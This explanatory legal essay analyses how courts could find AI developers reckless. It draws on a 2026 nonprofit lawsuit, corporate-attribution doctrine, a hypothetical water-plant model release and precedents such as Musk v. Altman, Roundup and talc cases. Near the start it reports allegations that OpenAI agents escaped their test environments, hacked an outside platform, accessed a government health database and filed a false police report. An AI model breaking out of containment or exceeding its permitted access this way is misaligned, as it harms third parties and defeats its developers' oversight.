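On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI, in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and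 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

The executives' statements are central to the nonprofits' case. The nonprofits quote Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, along with a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and then write that the defendants "are not wrong". They use the quotations to prove that the danger is real, but a chief executive's guess about the future is much weaker evidence of the future than of his state of mind. In a recklessness case, the same quotations would mainly prove what the speakers believed.

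The nonprofits also cite recent events, alleging that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. Other allegations include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If true, these incidents would be better evidence of awareness than any executive's percentage estimate, at least for harm that occurred after the companies learned of them.

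Some of the quotations need checking. The nonprofits write that Anthropic stated "just this week", in an amendment of 10 November, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, but Nolan had already quoted that warning from the original filing on 26 October. The two-week difference would matter if the harm had happened between those dates. The nonprofits also say Amodei's 25 percent estimate includes a large-scale biological attack, but their source for the attack is a 2023 news report, published two years before he gave the figure.

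The nonprofits can win without proving that any defendant was reckless, because they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, generally without proof that the business intended harm or knew about it. Private plaintiffs can get only an injunction or the return of their money, not compensation for injuries or punitive damages. They must also have lost money or property themselves, which is an obvious point for the companies to challenge, since the nonprofits are mostly worried about harm that hasn't happened yet.

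Awareness could still matter to the nonprofits' claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld part of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and it required proof that they had actually been aware of the hazard. If a judge applied the same rule to AI developers, the executives' warnings would help prove their awareness. The companies could respond by pointing to the benefits of AI, because courts weigh the harm against the social value of what caused it when deciding whether an interference is unreasonable.

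Claims Journal reported that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled on the allegations. Even if the nonprofits lose, their complaint may help later plaintiffs. It lists specific incidents and includes a warning that worse will follow, so a developer whose lawyers have read it will have difficulty saying that nobody told it about those incidents.

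## Whose awareness counts as the company's

A company has no mind, so a court deciding whether it was reckless must first decide whose awareness counts as the company's. The executive who warns the public about AI is often not the person who read the results of a failed test. The rules vary by claim and by country, so the same documents can be enough to prove a case under one rule but not under another.

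### One release, four people

Suppose four people had a part in the water-plant release. A tester recorded in the test log that the model had refused only 70 of 100 requests, but assumed the company would add a filter before the launch. The safety manager, who assumed the same, read the log and wrote in a one-page summary that refusals were "below target in one infrastructure area". The head of the launch team read the summary but not the log. She knew the filter would not be ready, but thought the shortfall was small and approved the release. The chief executive saw neither document, but a month earlier he had told a conference that AI might soon let amateurs attack water supplies.

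None of them was aware of the whole danger. The tester and the safety manager knew the model's test score. Only the head of the launch team, who did not know how bad the score was, knew that the filter was missing. The chief executive feared this kind of attack but knew nothing about this model.

The table shows whose state of mind could count as the company's under four rules.

| Rule | Tester | Safety manager | Head of launch team | Chief executive |
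|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. federal crimes: any employee doing their job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California punitive damages: officer, director or managing agent | No | If she shapes company policy | Probably | Yes |
| English common law: "directing mind and will" | No | No | If the board gave her full control of releases | If the board gave him full control of releases |
| UK statute since June 2026: senior manager | No | Possibly | Probably | Yes |

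### Any employee

Under US federal criminal law, a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of their job. Many states also apply this principle, called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). In Massachusetts, prosecutors must show that an individual committed the offence while working on a company project and had authority to act for the company on that project, according to the Supreme Judicial Court's decision in *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010).

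Even then, the tester's log would not be enough. He is an employee and knew the test score, but recklessness also requires disregarding the risk. He reported the failure and had no say in the release, so he did not disregard it. The head of the launch team did go ahead, but prosecutors would have to prove she knew both that the filter was missing and roughly how often the model failed. The company could also be liable through the safety manager alone. If the safety manager had learned that there would be no filter and toned down the summary to protect the launch date, she would have been aware of the danger and helped to bring it about.

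The *Model Penal Code* is narrower. For most serious crimes, including manslaughter, it makes a company liable only if the board or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence. In a state that follows the Code, the tester's state of mind would not count, and the safety manager's probably wouldn't either.

### Adding up what employees know

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to combine what several employees knew. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals and did not. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let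 a jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance because of it.

The jury still had to find that the bank had acted willfully. It could find this in the conduct of one employee or in what the judge called "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law. There was good evidence about individuals. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because the man was "a good customer". (The jury acquitted that head teller of aiding the bank's offence, and convicted the bank.)

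Massachusetts prosecutors tried to extend this reasoning to manslaughter in *Life Care*. A nursing-home resident with dementia had a doctor's order to wear a bracelet that locked the front doors when she came near them. An employee misunderstood an instruction and deleted the order from her treatment sheet. In April 2004 a substitute nurse relied on the sheet and did not check for the bracelet. The resident left in her wheelchair, fell down the front steps and died. The prosecutors wanted to convict the company by combining what its employees knew and did, even if no individual employee had committed a crime.

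The Supreme Judicial Court refused to add up several people's negligence to get recklessness, which it called "illogical". It held that at least one employee who acted, or failed to act, must have had the required state of mind. It cited five federal decisions supporting its view and one against, and distinguished *Bank of New England* as a regulatory case that essentially required only knowledge. Massachusetts civil courts also let plaintiffs pool the facts that employees know, but not their states of mind. However, *Commonwealth v. Martins Maintenance*, a later labour trafficking case, still describes pooled knowledge as a second route to corporate guilt.

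Another judge had already ruled that the nursing-home prosecution could continue on the conduct of one nursing supervisor, who had twice edited the treatment sheet without restoring the order. The case against the whole institution now depended on what she had been told. Colleagues testified that they had discussed the deletions with her, but she denied knowing about them when she edited the sheet.

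A federal ruling from the same year bears more directly on recklessness. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit considered a jury instruction on collective knowledge under the False Claims Act, which covers reckless as well as knowing falsehoods. Crowell's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes the court's objection to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge held by various corporate officials".

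The water-plant example consists almost entirely of such scraps. Pooling them would let a court say that the developer knew both the score and the state of the filter. *Farmer*, however, requires that someone actually inferred that people were in danger, and pooling doesn't show that any one person put the two facts together. Plaintiffs would do better in a court that applies an objective test of recklessness, because there they could argue about what a reasonable person would have concluded from the known facts. They would still have to persuade the judge to treat facts scattered among four employees as one set.

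Most courts would probably also refuse, for the same reason, to let plaintiffs combine the chief executive's speech with the tester's score. The speech is more useful as evidence about the head of the launch team. If she was in the audience, she had heard her boss describe this kind of attack as a real possibility, and a jury might doubt that she thought a shortfall in "one infrastructure area" was trivial.

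### Managing agents in California

For punitive damages in California, the hard question is usually who counts as a managing agent. The California Supreme Court settled this in *White v. Ultramar* (1999), where a zone manager had fired a convenience-store worker who had testified at a former manager's unemployment hearing. The court held that a managing agent must have substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy, and that the power to hire and fire staff is not enough. The zone manager qualified because she ran eight stores with a good deal of independence.

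Plaintiffs in later cases have easily failed this test. Proskauer's *CRST, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2017) describes a road-accident case in which an appeals court threw out the claim for punitive damages against a trucking company because its fleet manager could not set or change company policy. Horvitz & Levy (2013) reported that another court vacated a $4.8 million award against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The law firm described "corporate policy" as formal policies that affect a substantial part of the company and are likely to come to its leaders' attention.

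The tester is not a managing agent. If the safety manager only summarises results, she is in the same position as the fleet manager, but she may qualify if she writes the testing policy or decides what score is good enough. Her title does not matter. *White* repeats an earlier warning that a company cannot protect itself by giving someone a nonmanagerial title while leaving crucial policy decisions to them.

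The head of the launch team is a stronger candidate. Company policy required 99 refusals in 100, and she had the power to release a model that fell short. In the earlier insurance case, the court treated discretionary decisions by claims staff as an "ad hoc formulation of policy", and waiving a safety requirement looks similar. The developer would answer that one exception is not a formal policy, but that argument is weaker when the exception covers the company's main product and everyone who uses it.

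The chief executive qualifies automatically, as an officer, but he was not aware that this model was dangerous. Section 3294 also covers an officer who ratifies an employee's wrongful conduct. If the launch head had been reckless and the chief executive had read the log after the release, learned that she had gone ahead without the filter, and endorsed her decision, the plaintiffs could rely on his approval.

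### From directing minds to senior managers

English criminal law traditionally made it harder still to convict a large company. Under the identification rule, a company has a guilty state of mind only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will" has one. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, that person must have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant area. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate crime* (2020) reports that when prosecutors charged Barclays over events in the 2008 financial crisis, the courts found that even the bank's chief executive and finance chief did not meet the test in the circumstances.

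On that approach, the awareness of the head of the launch team counts as the company's only if the board gave her complete control over releases. If she needed the board's approval, prosecutors would have to show what the directors were aware of. Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2025* notes from the Barclays judgment that a company may also delegate its powers to a committee. A safety committee with final authority over releases might therefore be the directing mind for that purpose, though it is unclear how many members would have to understand the danger.

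The rule favoured big companies over small ones. In a small firm, one or two directors oversee everything, but the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) factsheet acknowledges that prosecutors had struggled to find anyone in a large firm who met the test. Parliament widened the test for economic crimes in 2023 and for all crimes this year. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, an organisation commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing, or deciding how to manage, a substantial part of the organisation's activities. Good compliance procedures are not a defence.

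The head of the launch team would probably be a senior manager at a company whose main business is releasing models. The safety manager might be one too, because Mills & Reeve think the definition can reach the heads of particular functions and strategic roles such as compliance. But no court has yet applied the test, and Willkie expect defendants to dispute what it means. Nor does the new rule let prosecutors pool knowledge. The senior manager must commit the whole offence, so if it requires recklessness, she must have been aware of the risk herself. (English law has a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on gross failures in how a company manages its activities and does not require proof that anyone was aware of the danger.)

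The statute may apply to a developer based in San Francisco. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that companies can still be liable for some conduct that takes place entirely abroad.

### Sign-offs, minutes and summaries

The test log is the best proof that the model failed, but it mostly proves what the tester knew. Plaintiffs also need the documents used to report the result to somebody with authority, and may have to get them through discovery.

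A single line in a sign-off record can show that one person had the relevant facts. Suppose the head of the launch team approved the release on a form that read "70/100 refusals; filter not available until next month". She would have had both facts in front of her when she signed, so the plaintiffs would no longer need to combine what different employees knew. A form with a ticked box marked "safety review complete" would help the defence, because it would suggest that she relied on other people's work.

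Committee minutes can prove that several people heard the same thing at the same time, but they are often too brief to be much use. An entry such as "The committee noted the evaluation results" doesn't show whether members discussed the results for an hour or never read them, so plaintiffs would also want the papers sent to the committee and testimony from those who attended.

The wording of a summary matters for a similar reason. "Below target in one infrastructure area" could describe 98 refusals or 70. If the board received only that description, this is good evidence that the directors did not know how bad the result was, and attention shifts to the manager who wrote it. If every earlier summary had given the numbers, a jury might wonder why nobody asked for them this time.

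In *Bank of New England*, too, much of the evidence of knowledge was information that had reached the people responsible. A project coordinator had sent all branch managers and head tellers a memo about multiple transactions, and an auditor had discussed the reporting duty with the two head tellers at the branch.

California plaintiffs may not need a document of this kind. In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002), a case about a fatal rollover, an appeals court held that a jury could consider what information a company had and how its managers made decisions, and infer that the information had reached the people who set policy. If the developer's procedures sent every score below 99 to the head of the launch team, the log and the procedures together might be enough to support that inference. The U.S. Supreme Court later vacated the judgment so that the state court could reconsider the size of the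 award, so *Romo* is a less secure precedent.

### What a company could have looked up

Some scholars would rather examine a company's information systems than search for a person who knew. Perrier builds on work by Mihailis Diamantis and Elise Bant, who have applied ideas about extended minds and systems to companies, and proposes a way to measure what a company knows. Each method of finding out a fact gets a score:

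score = 1 / (1 + T/T₀) × (1 − e)

T is the expected search time, T₀ is a reference time chosen to suit the context, and e is the chance of a wrong result, whether because the search misses a document, an AI model misreports one, or a check fails. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method. If that score reaches a set threshold, the company counts as knowing the fact.

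Perrier tried this on two imaginary firms with the same 62 documents and a threshold of 0.7. One used a slow keyword search, and the other used a faster search by meaning, followed by a language model. In the task meant to represent actual knowledge, both firms found the right answer. The slower firm took 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, so it did not count as knowing the fact. The faster firm took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83, which was enough to count. These figures imply a reference time of about ten seconds, at which even a perfect search fails if it takes longer than 4.3 seconds. No court would excuse a company because its staff needed six seconds to find a report. Perrier calls the simulation a toy, and the comparison was not neutral because some documents used euphemisms that a keyword search was likely to miss.

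The choice of reference time could also decide the water-plant case. Suppose anyone at the developer could have used an internal search tool to find out in 20 seconds, with a 5 percent chance of error, whether the model had failed an infrastructure test. The company counts as knowing if the reference time is one minute, which gives a score of 0.71, but not if it is ten seconds, which gives 0.32. Regulators could agree on a reference time in advance, but it would still be a policy choice about how hard a company should look.

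The main difficulty is that the score measures what the company could have found out, and a better formula would not fix that. Perrier partly accepts this, reserving "actual knowledge" for searches the company has run and calling an unused ability to search "constructive knowledge". But constructive knowledge is close to "should have known", which is a negligence standard. Even when the company has run a search, it might be that nobody opened the resulting report.

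The idea is more useful for proving willful blindness. If the head of the launch team suspected that the summary concealed a terrible score and could have checked in 20 seconds, her failure to check looks deliberate. The plaintiffs would first have to prove that she suspected it, and a message asking the safety manager to leave the numbers out would be far better evidence of that than the speed of the search tool.

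## The defence that the warnings were speculative

Even if the plaintiffs can prove that the head of the launch team read the score and that her chief executive had warned about this kind of attack, the developer will probably answer that the danger was speculative. That answer can contain four claims: that whoever estimated the danger had no method, that the speaker was giving an opinion or seeking publicity, that the warning concerned AI in general and not this model, and that experts honestly disagreed. Lawyers tend to make these claims together, but each needs its own reply, and honest disagreement is usually the hardest to overcome.

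OpenAI has already tried part of this defence in court, in a case about charity law.

### Musk v. Altman

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he helped found into a commercial business. Musk says he conceived of OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He thought Google's co-founder Larry Page was too relaxed about the dangers of AI. Musk hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, to explain those dangers to the jury.

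OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony. Its motion, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, described him as a "prominent AI doomer" and his views as "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist". According to Local News Matters, Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing on 13 March 2026 that she would probably let Russell testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to exclude at least his views on human extinction, arguing that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years without any scientific basis, and that jurors might start to worry about their own families. (Over ten years, those rates add up to a risk of between 10 and 26 percent, close to the range Nolan gives for Amodei.) Musk's lawyers replied that Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed.

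Gonzalez Rogers gave her ruling on 25 March, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She admitted three of Russell's four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more progress in understanding and controlling it, AI "presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects, and malfunction".
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at almost everything) despite the risks.

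She excluded the fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell had supported it with other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. She held that an expert may not simply pass on hearsay. She also found that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as proof, "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

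Musk's lawyer Steve Molo tried again before the session on 30 April, telling the judge that "we all could die because of AI" and that many experts agreed, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers would not allow talk of extinction or catastrophe. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. Russell testified the following Monday. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) described his evidence as the clearest technical warning of the trial so far, but one that left the central legal question unanswered.

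These rulings did not decide whether a jury may hear a chief executive's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Russell was repeating other people's figures, and Musk wanted to use them to show that AI could be catastrophic. Victims of a reckless release would instead offer Amodei's 25 percent estimate to prove what Amodei believed. Musk's claims also concerned promises about a charity, so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had consciously disregarded a danger to anyone's life.

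The finding of unfair prejudice is more of a threat to plaintiffs, because a judge can exclude a chief executive's words on that ground too. A developer would argue that jurors who had just heard about the end of the world could not calmly judge a claim about one small town's water. Gonzalez Rogers thought the opinions of Russell's that she admitted were not unfairly prejudicial to OpenAI, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself. Ordinary victims could not rely on that reasoning. But she also said that a party could ask to use excluded evidence to challenge a witness, and could ask her to reconsider a ruling if the other side opened the door. If a chief executive testified that he had always thought AI safe, the plaintiffs would have grounds to ask to bring up his own estimate of the risk.

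Gonzalez Rogers also excluded as hearsay a series of social media posts from 17 May 2024, in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. Musk said he wanted them only to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn sooner. The judge found them irrelevant for that purpose because Musk had already said that he discovered it, and hired lawyers to investigate, in 2023.

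An injured plaintiff might use the posts to show that OpenAI had been warned, if its leaders read them and they described the danger that later caused the injury. To prove that the warning was true, the plaintiff should call the former executive as a witness. Gonzalez Rogers allowed deposition testimony in which former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley discussed their own article in *The Economist*, but not testimony that quoted someone else's article in *The Wall Street Journal*.

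### A number with no method

Nobody can reliably calculate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count, and well-informed people give figures that differ enormously. A developer could argue that an executive who says "25 percent" is expressing a feeling rather than awareness of a risk.

This is a good objection to using the number as proof of how dangerous AI is, but not to using it as proof of what the executive believed, because people can be aware of a danger without calculating anything. Suppose a driver hears his brakes grinding, thinks they may fail and drives on. If they do fail, his guess is strong evidence that he was aware of the risk, even though he had no method for estimating it. Anyone suing him would still need a mechanic to testify that the brakes were worn. In an AI case, evidence of the actual danger would come from test results,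 earlier incidents or an expert.

The expert does not need an established method. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers admitted a damages expert's estimate that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. OpenAI and Microsoft objected that he had not followed an accepted method. She replied that the facts were unusual and that he had explained each factor, such as Musk's share of the early funding, and how the factors led to his range. She cited an earlier decision that experts in uncertain fields regularly come up with novel hypotheses.

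An AI safety expert who adopted an estimate as their own and explained each step might therefore do better than Russell. The expert would have to start from something measurable, such as how often a filter fails and how many people try to get past it. Even then, an estimate of the chance of extinction would be harder to defend than one for a hospital attack, because it frightens jurors more and is harder to check.

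### Opinion and publicity

A developer that defends its chief executive's warning as an honest opinion concedes that the chief executive believed it, which is the most important point for a plaintiff trying to prove awareness. Lawyers often dismiss a damaging remark as "just an opinion", and that can be a good defence against a claim that the remark was false. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about share offerings, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the court also reasoned that anyone who states an opinion implies that they hold it.

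The claim that the warning was publicity is more useful to the defence, because it implies that the speaker didn't mean the warning. The claim isn't absurd, since saying that a product could end the world also suggests that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors, recruits and journalists. Executives also joke and exaggerate. In The Decoder's version of Altman's 2015 remark, he said that AI would "sort of" lead to the end of the world. The four nonprofits' complaint leaves out "sort of", which makes the remark sound much more offhand.

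The best way to test whether an executive meant a public warning is to compare it with what he said and did in private. If he told his board the same thing and spent money on protection against the danger, he presumably believed it. If his private messages mock people who took the warning seriously, the defence that it was only publicity may succeed. However, a company that proves its warnings were insincere also proves that it misled the public about its own product, and customers or investors may sue over that instead.

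OpenAI filed its motion against Russell even though he and Altman had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The Decoder reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a double standard and pointed out that its lawyers had dismissed worries about a race at the expense of safety as irrelevant, although the company's own charter expresses that worry. The Midas Project is not a neutral observer, since OpenAI had served it with a broad subpoena in the same case.

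The accusation is fair as a criticism of the motion's language, which called Russell's testimony about extinction "alarmist" even though Altman had signed a statement calling the risk a global priority. But OpenAI's main legal argument was consistent with his signature. The 2023 statement gives no probability, so a person can sign it and still think an expert should not read other people's guesses to a jury. The argument about a race concerned relevance. Gonzalez Rogers rejected it when she admitted Russell's opinion on incentives, but a company can worry about something and still think it has no bearing on a particular lawsuit.

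Plaintiffs probably could not use the motion to stop OpenAI from taking a different position in a later case. Courts sometimes hold a party to a position that won it an earlier case, but OpenAI won because of the borrowed figures and the risk of prejudice, and the court did not find that the risk of extinction is imaginary. The inconsistency would be more useful in cross-examination. If Altman testified that fears of catastrophe were alarmist, a lawyer could show him the statement and ask whether he was being alarmist when he signed it.

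### Warnings about AI in general

The chief executive in the water-plant example feared that AI would help amateurs attack water supplies, but he had never heard of the failed test. His lawyers could argue that a general warning is no reason to hold back one release rather than another. If general fear were enough to prove recklessness, every release by a company whose leader signed the 2023 statement would be reckless, including releases of harmless models.

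That is partly right, and Amodei's 25 percent estimate also supports it. Plaintiffs need evidence about the model itself. Courts already accept one kind, a record of earlier complaints about the same product and harm. In *Pilliod v. Monsanto* (2021), a California Court of Appeal case about the weedkiller Roundup, Alva and Alberta Pilliod had both developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, after spraying Roundup for decades. The two sides agreed to tell the jury that 153 people had sued Monsanto over the same disease before Alva stopped spraying. Jurors could treat those suits as evidence that Monsanto was on notice of the claims, but not that the claims were true. The trial judge excluded the verdict in one of the cases because it came after the Pilliods had stopped using the product.

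The 33 coordinated suits over ChatGPT could serve the same purpose if a similar death happened now, but they would not help someone suing over a cyberattack.

Developers may make a more technical version of the argument about systems of many AI agents working together. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines agents from several companies each carrying out a small part of a crime, and suggests that a developer could call the result too remote to foresee because the agents can interact in so many ways. The developer might well be unable to predict how the harm would come about, but a person can be reckless without foreseeing that, as the nightclub owner was without knowing who would light the match. The developer would have a better defence if it had no reason to expect the kind of crime that occurred. Krook notes that internal tests and red-team reports might show that developers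 already knew of some of the possible crimes.

### Honest disagreement about the science

A developer that admits it heard a specific warning can still argue that it weighed the evidence and agreed with the scientists who thought the product was safe. Several courts have thrown out punitive damages on roughly this ground, sometimes while leaving the victim's compensation in place.

In the Fifth Circuit's *Satcher v. Honda Motor Company* (1995), a motorcyclist who had lost his leg in a collision with a car argued that Honda should have fitted leg guards. Honda knew that leg injuries were common. Its own crash tests in the 1960s suggested that guards reduced the impact on the leg in some angled collisions but might make other injuries worse when the motorcycle was hit from the side. In its report, Honda called the tests "a mere fragment" of a longer programme. The judges upheld the compensation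 but vacated the punitive damages because scientists genuinely disagreed about whether guards did more harm than good. In addition, no government had ever required guards, no independent professional body had recommended them, no manufacturer fitted them to motorcycles for the general public, and Honda's tests were inconclusive.

Honda disputed that leg guards were the right remedy, but did not dispute that riders were losing their legs. An AI developer could make the same argument about a strict filter that blocks both attackers and the engineers trying to protect a water plant. The argument would be serious if the company had measured both effects. It would be much weaker if the company had promised such a filter in its own safety framework. It would also be much weaker if the company's main rivals already used one, whereas Honda could say that the whole industry had rejected leg guards.

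In *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019), one of the *Johnson & Johnson Talcum Powder Cases* in the California Court of Appeal, scientists disagreed about whether the danger existed. Eva Echeverria had used the company's baby powder on her genital area since 1965, when she was 11, and learned in 2007 that she had ovarian cancer. Many of the company's documents appeared to show that it knew of the risk. A 1975 letter had the subject line "Talc in the Ovaries". In 1997 an outside consultant warned that at least nine studies had found a statistically significant association between talc and ovarian cancer, and that if the industry denied this, it might come to look like the cigarette industry. Emails from 2005 and 2006 discussed a project to "defend talc" and a wish to have "helpful" scientists take part in official reviews.

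The appeal judges held that a jury could find the subsidiary that made the powder negligent for failing to warn, because by 2007 a careful manufacturer could have concluded that the product was probably dangerous, even though the evidence was not definitive. They still let the trial judge order a new trial, because the evidence conflicted on whether talc had caused Echeverria's cancer. They also agreed with the trial judge that punitive damages were not justified, since nobody had shown conclusively that talc causes ovarian cancer. In 2006 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had rated this use of talc only "possibly" carcinogenic. The scientist who chaired that review testified for Echeverria, but admitted that he had not thought the evidence sufficient at the time. Her own cancer specialist had not warned patients about talc until the lawsuit.

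Two of the judges' other reasons are important for AI. They found no evidence that the subsidiary knew anything about the danger that outside scientists did not, and its criticisms of the studies largely matched those of independent bodies. An AI developer can seldom say that outsiders knew as much as it did. Any laboratory could study talc, but outsiders usually cannot test a model with its safeguards off, read the company's monitoring logs or see drafts of its red team's report. If the head of the launch team had a score that nobody outside the company had seen, an outside expert's confidence that such models were harmless would give her little reason to think so too.

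### Roundup

The courts took a much harsher view of Monsanto, although it too could point to scientific disagreement. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as "probably" carcinogenic in 2015, while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators did not consider it likely to cause cancer. Monsanto argued in the *Pilliod* appeal that selling a product without a cancer warning could not be malicious when regulators worldwide had concluded that it was not a human carcinogen.

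The argument failed, largely because of how Monsanto had dealt with the science. The Pilliods' trial judge found clear and convincing evidence of "continuous efforts to impede, discourage, or distort the scientific inquiry about glyphosate". On appeal, according to the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know's *Appeals court rejects Bayer bid to overturn Roundup trial loss*, the court agreed that there was substantial evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" and faulted Monsanto for not conducting adequate studies. Horvitz & Levy's *Divided Court of Appeal affirms $69 million punitive damages award* (2021) notes that one judge dissented, but only because he thought the punitive damages excessive. (The firm represented Monsanto.)

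The evidence in an earlier case, *Johnson v. Monsanto Co* (California Court of Appeal, 2020), included a 1999 email about an outside expert who had reviewed whether glyphosate could damage genes and had suggested further studies. A Monsanto toxicologist wrote that the company wanted somebody who was comfortable with the product's record and could influence regulators, and that "we simply aren't going to do the studies" the expert suggested. The toxicologist also described the company as "very vulnerable in this area". Monsanto later did some more testing, and the parties disagreed about whether it was enough. The court upheld punitive damages but reduced them.

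In both the talc and Roundup files, the company wanted friendly scientists to influence official reviews. The most convincing difference is what each company did about the uncertainty. The talc judges saw no sign that lobbying had affected the cancer agency's conclusion, whereas Monsanto's staff knew which studies might have answered the question and were reluctant to run them. A company that helped to keep a question open has a weak claim to have relied on that uncertainty in good faith.

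In the water-plant example, the developer might say that experts disagreed about whether written instructions would help a novice. Its position would resemble Honda's if it had paid for a trial with novices and got an ambiguous result, but would be more like Monsanto's if the head of the launch team had cancelled the trial because a bad result would be awkward.

The Roundup cases did not end the disputed-science defence. In a 2022 case, the California Court of Appeal reversed a punitive award against Whittaker, a talc supplier, although Whittaker did not contest the finding of negligence. Daily Journal's *Judge vacates $950M in punitive damages in Johnson & Johnson talc verdict* (2026) reports that Los Angeles judge Ruth Ann Kwan also threw out a punitive award in March 2026. She left in place the jury's finding that baby powder had caused the cancer mesothelioma, but found no clear and convincing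 evidence of malice.

| Case | Product | Jury's punitive award | Amount left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Satcher* (1995) | Motorcycle | $2 million | None |
| *Echeverria* (2019) | Baby powder | $347 million | None |
| *Johnson* (2020) | Roundup | $250 million | About $10 million |
| *Pilliod* (2021) | Roundup | $2 billion | About $69 million |
| Whittaker (2022) | Talc | $3 million | None |
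| Los Angeles talc case (2026) | Baby powder | $950 million | None |

The Roundup decisions have also lost some of their practical importance. On 25 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto in another Roundup case, *Monsanto v. Durnell* (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, 2026). Federal pesticide law now bars state-law claims that a label should have carried a cancer warning when the EPA had approved the label without one. California's courts had previously allowed such claims (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure-to-Warn Claims*, 2026). But in *Durnell* the Court interpreted a statute about pesticide labels and did not decide what counts as conscious disregard. The case would matter more to AI developers if Congress gave a federal agency similar control over warnings about models.

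A developer that wants to rely on regulators' views also has to get those views before the jury. In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI could not use documents showing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to its restructuring. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine.

### Being unsure and being aware

A risk is by definition uncertain, so "we weren't sure" cannot be a complete answer to a charge of recklessness. People who are unsure whether something will go wrong are usually aware of a risk, unlike people who are sure that nothing will.

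The better argument for the defence is that these cases involve an unusual kind of uncertainty, about whether the hazard exists at all. When somebody fires a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, everyone agrees that bullets kill, and the only doubt is whether the bullet is in line. With talc, the doubt was whether the product could cause the harm in the first place. A company might reasonably treat a hazard that may not exist differently from one that definitely exists but may not strike.

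The *Model Penal Code* does not draw that line, because its definition of recklessness covers a risk that a fact exists as well as a risk that a result will follow. The two kinds of doubt can also be combined. Suppose the head of the launch team thought there was an 80 percent chance that the red team was wrong and the instructions were useless to a novice. If the red team was right, she thought there was a 10 percent chance that somebody would use them to attack a water plant. She believed, in effect, that the release carried this risk of an attack:

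20% × 10% = 2%, or 1 in 50

She could honestly testify that she thought the red team was probably wrong and still have been aware of a 1 in 50 chance of poisoning a town, even if she never calculated it. Under the reasoning in *People v. Hall*, a jury could find that risk substantial, though the developer could argue that it falls short of California's test for punitive damages. Sincere doubt about the science therefore doesn't rule out awareness of a risk, but it can show that the risk she perceived was too small to meet the legal standard.

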